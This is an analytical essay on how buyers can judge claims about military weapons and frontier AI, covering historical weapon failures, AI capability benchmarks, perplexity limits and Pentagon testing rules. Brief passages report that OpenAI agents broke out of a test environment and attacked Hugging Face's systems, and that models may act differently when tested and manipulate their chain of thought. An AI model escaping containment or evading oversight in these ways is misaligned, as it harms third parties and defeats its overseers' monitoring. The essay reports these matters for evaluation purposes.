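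OpenAI also announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By its definition, such a system works under a person's direction and completes clearly specified research tasks, some of which would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and did the measurements. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the definition, but someone who read only the announcement could easily think the system works more independently than it does.

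How much OpenAI's researchers use the agents is better evidence that the agents are useful. In October the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at list prices, up from $600 in mid-August. OpenAI could have used that computing power for other work, so it presumably expects some benefit. But heavy use doesn't prove good results, and some researchers complained about low-quality output and poor judgement. OpenAI also published the 25% figure alongside the 79% figure, disclosing more than the makers of laser-guided bombs did when they advertised one bomb per target.

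Anthropic instead estimated that Claude led 26% of all its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction, under supervision, and the estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude itself. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so comparing it with Anthropic's 26% doesn't show which company's agents are better.

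### Outside tests of restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, because the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but most outsiders couldn't try it themselves.

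The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested it that month. In a simulated attack on a company's network, the model completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The simulation had no active defenders, much like a missile test against a drone that flies straight, so it didn't show whether the model could break into a well-protected network.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level. The test is still strong evidence of danger, because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 97%. The institute's result supports Anthropic's general claim that the model was unusually capable, but not the specific claim about thousands of flaws. Outsiders can check the claim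 about flaws gradually, as software makers confirm and repair them.

Anthropic published testimonials for a later version, Mythos 5.2, from customers who said it found problems that other models missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found these more substantial than the earlier testimonials. But a company chooses which testimonials to print, and they don't show how often the model missed a problem or reported one that wasn't there. Mowshowitz also thinks that Fable 5.2, the version on general sale, is not noticeably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes.

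Outside evaluators can also depend on the developer for information. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. It estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR didn't run a controlled experiment, and The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic blacked out much of the evidence that METR had considered most useful. Readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see, much as the public had to trust the 1996 summary of GAO's secret audit of the Gulf War.

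In an earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR concluded that further development along current trends would pose a low risk of certain dangers. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on OpenAI's statements about the model's expected abilities and training. METR disclosed that it had relied on these statements, and no outsider could have learned some of this information alone. But such an evaluation is only partly independent, because a false statement from the developer could lead to a wrong conclusion even if the evaluator ran every test properly.

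### When tests underestimate a model

The weapons in the earlier sections mostly did worse than promised. AI models can also do better than their published results suggest, and a buyer who underestimates them may leave a network undefended or reject a useful tool.

Claims about frontier AI models are most often wrong because they rely on old results. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and video editing, well enough for a paying client. At its launch, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, more than six times as many. The newer test also used better scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, so the model may account for only part of the rise. Several more capable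 models have come out since, and quoting the 2.5% as current is probably a larger error than most advertisers make.

Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The removal makes the test harder, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

A badly designed test can also hide an ability. In GPT-6 Astra's experiment, a limit on output stopped 22% of runs from producing an answer. A limit with that effect would reduce a 90% success rate to about 70%. Models may also behave differently when they recognise they are being tested. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects them to become more aware of this as they improve. He also warned in September that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, is becoming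 less reliable. According to Kahn, advanced models can manipulate this text or complete some complex tasks without writing any.

Underestimating a model can have serious consequences outside a test. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training while it strengthened its controls. The incident is much better evidence of what the agents could do than a benchmark score, but it doesn't show how often they could repeat it.

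In the METR study *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that help with AI research are also becoming harder to measure. In general, a test loses its value when models solve nearly all of it. If one model solves 98 of 100 tasks, a much better one can score only two points higher.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

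On 22 November Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that would avoid some of these problems. AI companies first train a language model to predict the next token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well the model does this on text it hasn't seen before. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

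log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Researchers also call this quantity the loss. A lower loss means better predictions and, unlike a benchmark score, the loss never reaches a maximum.

OpenAI published its own values, measured on its internal source code. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026). With natural logarithms, this corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about e^0.99 ≈ 2.7 equally likely tokens. Pachocki expects important new abilities at values between 0.68 and 0.70, or about two equally likely tokens, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

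Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called a week later for agreed limits with safeguards before each step up.

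Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after the model has learned to predict text and has it practise tasks such as writing code and solving science problems.

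Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence that these later gains matter. Among downloadable models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch's capability index still rose over time, at about 52% of the speed of the best downloadable models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by only about half. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds, especially since a cap would give companies a reason to put more effort into the later stages of training.

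Models from different companies are also difficult to compare because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. One divides the passage into 1,000 tokens, so its log-perplexity is 0.80. The other uses 1,300 tokens and scores 0.62, which is past Pachocki's range. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of this problem.

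Choosing the text is harder. OpenAI's source code is a good test because it is private, so other companies' models are unlikely to have trained on it, but that also prevents outsiders from repeating the measurement. An independent body could keep a secret set of new texts and test every company's models on it.

Even then, perplexity would be most useful for tracking a developer's progress or setting a limit, and much less useful for choosing a product. The Norden bombsight's specification had the same drawback, since it gave only the sight's own error, which was a poor predictor of where the bombs would land.

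### The Pentagon and Anthropic's warning

The public evidence is weakest for military uses. Neither Admiral Cooper's praise for AI in the Iran war nor the government's court statement about Grok included an error rate or a comparison with planners who worked without a frontier model. A model's developer may not know much more, because records of how officers used the model on a classified network usually stay on that network.

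Civilian tests fill only a little of this gap. A high score in coding or physics doesn't show whether a model would notice that the record of a military site is ten years out of date. Epoch's results give some reason for concern, since the models did worst at work that needed judgement. But those tasks weren't military, and a model with access to recent satellite pictures might catch errors that tired analysts miss. Only a test on realistic targeting files, some with deliberate errors, could show whether models catch such mistakes reliably.

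In the best-known dispute over military use, the seller urged caution. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said frontier models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

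Amodei's warning deserves more weight than a typical seller's claim, because Anthropic risked losing a large customer by making it. Barth, who sold the Norden bombsight, and Raytheon, which made the Patriot, had good reason to encourage confidence in their products. But Anthropic also had other motives. It has built its reputation on safety, and many people object to autonomous weapons on moral grounds, however reliable the weapons are.

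The Pentagon's strongest argument was about authority rather than reliability. It can reasonably say that elected governments and the law should decide how the armed forces use a product, and that a private company shouldn't have a veto. Someone could accept this argument and still believe Amodei was right about the technology, in which case the Pentagon would have the right to put Claude in control of a weapon but would be unwise to do so.

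The warning was also a judgement rather than a measurement. "Not reliable enough" could mean one wrong decision in ten or one in 10,000, and the acceptable rate depends on the weapon. A system that intercepts missiles over an empty sea can tolerate mistakes that would be disastrous in a city. The number of weapons using the same model also matters, because a decoy that fools one drone may fool all 1,000 that share its model, whereas 1,000 human operators would probably not all make the same mistake.

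Amodei was describing the models of early 2026, and companies have since released considerably more capable ones. His warning may now be too pessimistic for some uses, but better scores in mathematics and coding don't show that. As with the Excalibur shell, a buyer needs results for the current version against a current opponent.

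## Why buyers believe inflated claims

Buyers often had evidence against a claim before they relied on it. Navy calculations from 1958 showed that the Sparrow missile would have trouble at low altitude, and in 1939 a visiting physicist told the Bureau of Ordnance that its engineers weren't testing the magnetic exploder properly. Lin calls this error excessive technological optimism, a tendency to ignore or play down information that would have moderated the claims, and offers psychological, cultural and organisational explanations for it (*On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Texas National Security Review, 2026). His examples are mostly missile defence, rail guns, hypersonic missiles and lasers, so the Sparrow and the magnetic exploder can serve as a separate test of his account.

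### Psychological explanations

People who commit the planning fallacy estimate a project's time, cost and risk from the best case and ignore how similar projects turned out. The fallacy explains why weapons are late and expensive better than it explains why they are inaccurate. The American planners of 1942 looked at earlier raids, but they went wrong because there had been so few.

Motivated reasoning explains the cases better. People tend to demand much more proof before accepting unwelcome evidence than welcome evidence. The Bureau of Ordnance adopted the magnetic exploder after one success in two live shots. But it rejected the results of Lockwood's three shots through a net, which showed that torpedoes ran too deep, until the head of the Navy intervened. Lin also lists the habit of crediting successes to skill and blaming failures on outside causes. The Bureau blamed submarine captains,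 and the Sparrow's testers blamed poor maintenance.

Buyers who settle on a first impression also usually settle on a good one, because almost every programme starts with some encouraging result. Early results can be misleading even if nobody is biased. Suppose ten rival designs each hit 50% of the time, and each fires ten test shots. The best scorer will hit about 74% of the time on average, purely by luck, and will fall back to 50% in use. Such luck can cause a moderate drop in accuracy, but not a fall from 71% to 8%.

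### Culture, rivalry and deliberate misstatement

The American military teaches soldiers a "can-do" ethos of never accepting defeat, which helps in battle but can make a technical warning sound like defeatism. The Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it. A RAND study cited by Lin found that people in the programme believed managers had to stay positive rather than dwell on problems. In 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called missile defence "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, cost tens of billions of dollars and never put a defensive weapon into service.

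Culture doesn't explain why some weapons failed and others worked. Lockwood and the Bureau's chief served in the same navy and disagreed about the same torpedo. German torpedoes had nearly the same faults. The secret proximity fuze worked, and its engineers also needed a can-do attitude, because British scientists had doubted that anyone could make one for shells during the war. Military culture also allows scepticism. In *Crack in the Foundation*, McMaster (2003), then an Army lieutenant colonel, called it an unfounded assumption that information technology would lift the fog of war.

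Rivalry between the services gives each a reason to oversell its weapons, especially when money is short. The Air Corps, for example, used the Norden bombsight to win public support. But rivals also look for each other's mistakes. Supporters of bombers were among the strongest skeptics of nuclear missiles, and Barry Goldwater made missile accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign, according to *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), an unsigned blog post.

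Some officials may knowingly misstate the facts. A programme can't prove its worth if someone cancels it early, so its manager has good reason to hide problems. Lin calls this strategic misrepresentation and admits that outsiders can't tell it from sincere belief.

People's actions give some clues about whether they believed the claims. The Navy removed the gun from the F-4, which put its own pilots at risk if the missiles failed. Admiral Christie kept using magnetic exploders on his submarines for months after Nimitz had ordered the Pacific Fleet to disconnect them. Both decisions suggest confidence in the weapons. But war planners used realistic practice scores for the Norden bombsight while publicists said it could drop a bomb into a pickle barrel, so at least some people in the service knew that the public claim was false. Checking a seller's honesty would therefore catch some inflated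 claims but miss those that the seller believes.

### The belief that the enemy will not respond

The physicist Herbert York called the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage the "fallacy of the last move". Lin's main example is an early-1970s technology that let one missile carry several nuclear warheads to separate targets. American policymakers expected their lead in miniaturisation to last a generation, but the Soviet Union soon built its own version of the technology and put it on larger missiles, which could carry more warheads.

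The result left both countries less secure. If it takes two warheads to destroy a missile in its silo, an attacker with one warhead on each missile uses up two missiles for every one it destroys. With ten warheads on each missile, the attacker can use one missile to destroy five, so each side has a reason to strike first in a crisis.

Excalibur's decline in Ukraine is the closest parallel among the earlier cases. Its testers did consider jamming, but they may have mistakenly treated success against one set of jammers as a lasting result. Other weapons failed even though the enemy did little to counter them. Japan did nothing to cause the Mark 14's faults. The Sparrow's success rate fell by more than half between production tests and ordinary firings in the United States. Iraq's Scuds broke up because engineers had modified them to fly further, and the debris accidentally confused the Patriot.

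### AI and the defence entrepreneurs

Some newer companies say they can avoid the failures of older defence contractors. Traditional "cost-plus" contracts cover a contractor's costs and add a fee, so delay can be profitable. The newer companies say they spend private money first, deliver a basic product quickly and improve it through software updates. Lin observes that their confidence is based on this business model and design philosophy, not on an established record. Spending private money gives a company a reason to finish quickly, but it also makes it more desperate for a sale.

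The entrepreneurs have a better argument about the technology itself. Lin distinguishes "artifactual" technologies, such as a gun with a longer range, from "architectural" ones, which organise existing equipment more effectively. The shipping container was architectural because it changed how ships, cranes and trucks worked together. The companies say AI is architectural too. Physics limits software less than it limits a rail gun, an electromagnetic weapon whose barrel wore out quickly, and developers can change software without rebuilding a factory.

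Software can be easy to change and still be unreliable. *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, argues that software becomes reliable only when people use it in real operations and correct the errors, and that even slightly different conditions can expose new ones. An update can therefore fix one fault while making earlier test results less relevant.

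Generals and officials have compared AI with the nuclear arms race and the Industrial Revolution. Lin treats such statements as signs of what officials consider important, not as measurements, and argues that AI is so broad that it can only be judged case by case. He lists four successes: software that helps satellites detect missile launches, a radar warning receiver for a fighter, a search tool for policy documents and a system that predicts faults in more than 3,000 aircraft. But he gives no error rate for any of them. He cites the maker's announcement for the satellite software and a blog run by Amazon's cloud-computing business for the fault-prediction system. These systems may work well, but this is the kind of evidence he warns buyers about.

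The failures Lin describes all involve recognition. One program drew the same box around a tree that it had just drawn around a person. Marines evaded another system by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding a small tree in front of themselves and somersaulting for more than 1,000 feet. Lin also presents the experimental program that was right about 25% of the time as a failure of Project Maven, but the article he cites describes it as an Air Force program and doesn't support that link. People can also accept bad news about a well-known system too easily.

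### Why users may trust a weapon more than its makers

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie drew on 140 interviews with guidance specialists, officers and defence officials to study how engineers and officers came to believe that nuclear missiles were accurate. He found that the people who produced the accuracy figures were often less sure of them than the people who relied on them. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), he named this pattern after the shape of a graph. Uncertainty is fairly high among the people who make a technology, lower among its users, and highest among people who oppose it or support a rival.

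Makers know which assumptions are weak and which test results needed interpretation, while users may see only the final number. Makers may also keep their doubts private. In *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of people who model infectious diseases, one modeller says it is "very dangerous to say you don't believe this model before you start", because policymakers may then ignore good advice. Secrecy rules give weapons designers another reason to stay silent. *STS and its Challenging Obligations*, an interview (Schyfter and MacKenzie, 2018), discusses the rules, backed by harsh criminal penalties, that bound the nuclear weapons specialists MacKenzie had spoken to.

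Maven seems to fit the pattern. Some staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated records, but Palantir later said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

The reverse happened with the Mark 14. Submarine crews lost confidence first, probably because they saw their torpedoes fail against real ships, while the Bureau and Christie, who had helped develop the exploder, kept defending it. Nobody has ever fired a nuclear missile in war, so its users had no combat experience to compare with the official figure. If this explanation is right, users should be most overconfident about weapons they rarely use, or whose mistakes they rarely see.

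People who work closely with a technology can also miss its faults. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, found that they were sometimes worse than users at spotting problems in their own models. The blog post on MacKenzie raises another objection, that his graph mixes distance from the technology with politics. Critics can be as self-interested as sellers. Goldwater doubted missiles partly because he wanted more bombers, and Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, notes that different groups used the same uncertainty to argue for bombers, for cancelling a new missile and for larger warheads.

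### Does secrecy cause failure?

Secrecy can protect a false claim by excluding critics. According to an article in The New York Review of Books, the results of American missile tests were among the government's most closely guarded secrets, and this helped keep a problem called "bias" half hidden for a decade. Bias is the distance between the centre of a group of shots and the centre of the target. Secrecy also slows feedback from users, as it did when the Navy hid the magnetic exploder from its own crews. It also makes it easier for the people running a programme to evaluate their own work, as the Patriot office did with help from the missile's maker.

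But all these problems can occur without secrecy. The Mark 14's depth gear wasn't secret, and crews had a version of the exploder with the same contact mechanism. They still didn't find the faults, because practice torpedoes ran under their targets.

In a similar case from finance, banks used a standard mathematical model to value bundles of debt before the 2008 crisis. MacKenzie, in *End-of-the-World Trade*, reports that he couldn't find a single insider with complete confidence in it. Rating agencies still treated the results as solid enough to grade the bundles, and investors relied on the grades. Outsiders trusted the method too much even though they could examine it. One agency even supplied its software to people in the market.

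Secret projects may also fail for other reasons, such as haste. Suppose half of rushed projects fail and a fifth of unhurried ones do, whether or not they are secret. If 80% of secret projects are rushed and 20% of open ones are, the failure rates are

secret: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%

open: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%.

If haste causes failures and secret weapons are often rushed, secrecy would look harmful even if it had no effect. The earlier cases are too few to separate the effects of secrecy and haste, but they show that neither one determines whether a weapon works. The magnetic exploder was secret and failed after 19 years of development. The United States publicly announced the ground-launched bomb it rushed to Ukraine, and that failed too. The proximity fuze was both secret and rushed, and it worked.

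The evidence is stronger that secrecy delays the discovery of a fault. Classifying the F-117's results kept GAO's full audit from the public for almost a year after the auditors finished it, though it didn't make the bombs less accurate. Delay does more damage when it keeps a fault hidden until a war begins. Because of secrecy, crews discovered the magnetic exploder's repairable faults in combat rather than in peacetime exercises.

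Sometimes the military has to exclude the best-informed people. Thousands of people in Minab could have told American planners that the building on their target list was a school, but no military can publish such a list before an attack.

### The cost of too much doubt

Looking only at weapons that disappointed makes optimism seem less justified than it is. GPS succeeded despite serious doubts in the 1970s. In 1977 GAO criticised the programme because its future users hadn't formally established that they needed it. That was a reasonable concern, but people often can't say how much they need something they have never had. Even in 1991 a portable military receiver weighed eight kilograms. American forces now use GPS in nearly every vehicle, ship, aircraft and guided weapon, and worry that they depend on it too much.

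A weapon that often misses can also be worth buying. *A Well-Constructed Missile Test is a Plus*, from the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favours missile defence, notes that the Navy's Aegis system failed to destroy its target in six of 30 tests. If each interceptor works 80% of the time and failures are independent, firing two gives a 96% chance of destroying the target. Combat could be harder than the tests, but rejecting the system for those six failures would have been a mistake. Similarly, if Ukraine had waited for a shell that couldn't be jammed, it would have lost the months in which most Excalibur shells hit their targets.

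Overly optimistic buyers also spend money that could have gone elsewhere. Lin points to Germany's V-2 missile and Me-262 jet fighter, which were technically advanced but took resources from weapons that already worked.

### Where Amara's law fits

The futurist Roy Amara said that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Lin uses this rule, known as Amara's law, to explain how the Pentagon can be both too hopeful and too doubtful. The law fits only some of the weapons well.

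| Technology | Early expectations | Later result | Fit with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow missile | Far too high | Kill rate rose from 8% to 27% by 1991 | Fairly good |
| Norden bombsight | Far too high | Better tactics improved accuracy, but the sight hardly changed | First half only |
| Rail gun | Too high | The Navy cancelled it in 2021 | First half only |
| GPS | Too low | American forces came to depend on it | Second half only |
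| Proximity fuze | Too low among British scientists | It worked in combat within three years | Poor |
| Excalibur shell | Mostly justified at first | Hit rate in Ukraine fell to 6% | Poor |

Early doubts about GPS were the opposite of the short-run overestimation that Amara's law describes, although Lin offers GPS as a typical example. Excalibur performed well at first and badly later because Russian forces adapted, and the law doesn't account for such adaptation.

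The law also sets no time limit, so a seller can describe almost any failure as a short-run problem. The Navy spent about $500 million on its rail gun over 15 years, and a supporter could still say it was too early to judge.

Frontier AI models don't fit this pattern neatly either. A buyer who had planned around the first Remote Labor Index score, which measured how well AI agents completed freelance projects, would have underestimated the technology in the short run.

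## How defence buyers can check a claim about military AI

Buyers need tests that distinguish good systems from bad ones, because if they had distrusted every claim, they would have turned down GPS and the proximity fuze. In the United States, DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, oversees such tests. The office has real power over large conventional weapons, but much less over software that picks out targets.

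### What the Pentagon's test office can block

Under the U.S. Code, a major weapon programme can't go beyond its first small production batches, called low-rate initial production, until operational testing is complete. That testing can't begin until the Pentagon's director of operational testing has approved the plan. According to a summary of the U.S. Code, employees of a contractor that worked on the system may not run these tests, and a test done only by computer simulation doesn't count as operational testing.

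The decision on full production then has to wait until the director has reported to the Secretary of Defense and Congress's defence committees have received the report. The law, as printed in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), doesn't require the report to be favourable, which is how weapons that fall short of their reliability targets still go into full production. Officials can also send a weapon into operational use before that decision. The director then has to report on it but has no veto.

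These rules cover only major programmes. Many newer systems go through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes and quick purchases. In February 2026 DOT&E was overseeing 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) that quotes Congress's auditors. Some DOT&E staff told the auditors they feared the services could use this route to avoid tests. They did not say this was an established practice, but DOT&E was overseeing so few of these efforts that a service could do it easily.

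### The test office after the 2025 cuts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the cuts to DOT&E in May 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025), he said they would save $300 million a year and remove redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

The office has since recovered slightly, from 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025 to 45 in January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The four groups that oversee air, naval, land and space weapons had 62 posts before the cuts and 28 in January. Over about the same period, the list of programmes under oversight shrank from 265 to 173, so each post in those groups went from covering about four programmes to about six. The earlier workload may have been lighter still, because GAO's breakdown accounts for only 89 of the 126 posts that existed before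 the cuts.

The cuts also left gaps in expertise in areas such as electronic warfare, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Electronic warfare includes the jamming that defeated the Excalibur shell.

Two other changes made secret weapons harder to check. The Pentagon stopped DOT&E's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that stored DOT&E's test data. The institute's president told staff that the notice ended "all IDA tasks" for DOT&E, according to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank*. For about two months, DOT&E's staff had trouble getting the data. They also lost some of their secure rooms for working on classified programmes.

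Some of the cuts may have been justified, since GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. But as of May 2026, according to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had not given Congress a justification for the cuts or the required analysis of their effects. In the 2026 defence act, Congress told the Pentagon to request enough money for the testing office to do its legal duties.

Amy Henninger became director of DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons testing office, on 23 March 2026. An acting head had led the office for about ten months (DOT&E, *Directors, Past & Present*). At her confirmation hearing, Henninger promised "speed and automation everywhere I possibly can", but not at the expense of live tests (Defense One, *More automation—that's what the pick to lead Pentagon weapons testing wants*, 2025).

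DOT&E sometimes ends its oversight of a weapon because the weapon has worked. In June 2025 the Air Force dropped 14 GBU-57 bunker-busting bombs on Iranian nuclear sites, and the office then removed the bomb from its oversight list. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, the office reported that the bombs had guided accurately to their aim points and functioned as intended. Fourteen successes in 14 drops give 95% confidence that the bomb works at least 81% of the time under similar conditions. Ending oversight may be reasonable for a bomb whose design rarely changes, but it would be a bad rule for software, which can change every month.

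### Rules for autonomous weapons and AI

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review most of these weapons before development and again before troops receive them. Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon's behaviour changes, for example through further machine learning, they must test it again.

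The deputy secretary can waive the directive's senior review when the need is urgent. A weapon whose operator chooses each target doesn't need the review, and software like Maven probably doesn't either, because it proposes targets for a person to approve. The directive therefore does little to stop someone from approving a list of targets without properly checking it.

A Pentagon manual of December 2024 covers operational tests of AI-enabled systems. In its latest annual report, DOT&E adds that it wants to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration, build diagnostic tools into software so that faults show up early, and "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests. Combining the tests could reveal faults while they are still cheap to fix, but it could also hide a bad result among good ones. Suppose a system succeeds in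 190 of 200 contractor trials and 18 of 30 operational ones. The combined success rate is 90%, although the system succeeded in only 60% of trials with ordinary users.

In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for the Pentagon's test policies, such as involving testers when officials first plan a purchase, testing in short, repeated rounds and asking users for feedback throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the Warren letter.

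Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E with its own legal powers. Its Ministry of Defence relies more on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Unlike a single accuracy figure, a safety case ties the evidence to a stated use. But the team that wants the system usually assembles the case, so someone outside the team has to check it for omissions. JSP 936, a set of rules issued in 2024, also makes a senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for its AI.

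### Writing a claim that can fail

Suppose a company offers a program that finds mobile missile launchers in pictures from a drone, and says it is 90% accurate. No test could prove this wrong, because the company could choose the pictures and the meaning of "accurate" afterwards. The buyer could rewrite the claim like this:

- Version 4.2, at a fixed alarm threshold, marks at least 90% of launchers within ten seconds when the drone passes 2 to 5 kilometres away.
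- It wrongly marks no more than one in 1,000 other trucks.

The buyer should calculate the predictive value for the intended use. If an area contains ten launchers and 2,000 other trucks, the program should find about nine of the launchers. With one false alarm per 100 ordinary trucks, it would also mark 20 of those trucks, so only 31% of the vehicles it marked would be launchers. With one per 1,000, it would mark two ordinary trucks, and the predictive value would be 82%.

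The contract also has to define a miss. A late answer, a crash or a blank screen should count as one, because each would leave a crew in combat without a target. Testers should discard a trial only for reasons listed in advance, such as a broken drone, and whoever decides whether to discard it shouldn't know how the program did. These rules would prevent disputes over which trials to exclude, which can decide the result of a small missile test.

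### Choosing the number of trials

To show a 90% success rate with 95% confidence, testers need 29 trials without a failure, 46 with one or 61 with two. All three plans are equally strict with a program that is only 90% reliable, but the longer ones are fairer to a good program:

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 90% | If it is 95% | If it is 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
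| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 23% | 56% |
| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 32% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 41% | 88% |

With the shortest plan, the buyer would reject a program with a true success rate of 98% about 44% of the time. A company whose program is that good should therefore welcome the longer test.

The buyer has to choose a test plan before starting. If a tester plans 29 trials but extends the test to 46 after one failure and to 61 after a second, a program that succeeds 90% of the time has about a 9% chance of passing, almost twice the chance shown in the table.

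Each important condition needs its own trials. The buyer might choose a clear day, night, haze, camouflage nets, launchers half hidden by trees and a region the company has never photographed. At 61 trials each, these six conditions require 366 trials. Even a program that succeeds 98% of the time in every condition would have only about a 45% chance of passing all six (0.88⁶). The buyer should therefore approve the program for the conditions it has passed and tell crews which ones it hasn't, rather than require it to pass all six.

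That would be far too many shots for an expensive missile, but testing a recognition program doesn't use up a weapon. Testers can fly one drone past the same few launchers many times, moving and hiding the launchers between passes. They should count each pass as one trial, because the program will probably be right about all or none of ten pictures taken seconds apart.

Testing for false alarms takes more trials, but they are cheaper because buyers can use recorded pictures of ordinary traffic. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is no more than one in 1,000, a buyer needs to test the system on about 3,000 different trucks without a false alarm.

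DOT&E also promotes design of experiments, a method in which testers vary several conditions at once. If half the night trials also use nets, each of those trials gives information about both night and nets. This saves trials when the effects of the two conditions roughly add up. The results can mislead if nets matter only at night and the testers analyse each condition separately.

### Secret pictures, ordinary crews and a paid opponent

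The company should never see the test pictures. A government laboratory can collect them with its own drones and run the program on a computer with no outside connection. The company would learn its score for each condition, but not which pictures the program got wrong. It could still improve its score by submitting many versions and keeping the one that happened to suit the test, so the laboratory should limit the number of attempts and save an unused set of pictures for the final decision.

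Testers should then have ordinary crews use the program, with the training and time they would have in combat, because the crews and the program will be used together in war. Testers can divide the same cases at random between crews with the program and crews without it. If crews find 80% of the launchers without the program and 85% with it, but the program finds 95% by itself, the crews are probably ignoring some of its correct answers.

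Testers should plant errors in some of the test cases, such as a file that lists a closed barracks as active. A crew that approves nearly everything the program suggests will look fast and accurate until it reaches these cases. The planted errors should be rare enough that crews don't start expecting them.

The buyer also needs a red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system. Its pay should depend partly on succeeding, because a team that works for the programme office may not want to embarrass its colleagues. It could try paint, heaters, cardboard or false launchers, as the Marines who hid in boxes did. The team should report the cheapest trick that worked, how long it took to find and how far it reduced detection. If two people can hide a launcher in an afternoon with $300 of netting, an enemy army can too. A success rate would be less useful to a commander, because the team changes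 its methods as it learns.

### Checking updates and recording combat

A test result applies only to the version tested. If the company sends an update each week, repeating 366 live trials every time would be impractical, but the laboratory can test each new version on its sealed pictures within hours. It can save live trials for large changes and for regular checks against the enemy's latest countermeasures.

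The most useful test compares the old and new versions on the same pictures. Suppose that on 400 pictures the new version corrects 12 of the old version's mistakes and makes two new ones. If the versions were equally good, a result this favourable to the new one would occur less than 1% of the time. But if both new mistakes are school buses marked as launchers, the buyer should still hold back the update.

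After purchase, each use should leave a record that an outsider with clearance can audit. The record should contain:

- the software version, the date, the place and the weather
- what the program marked and how confident it was
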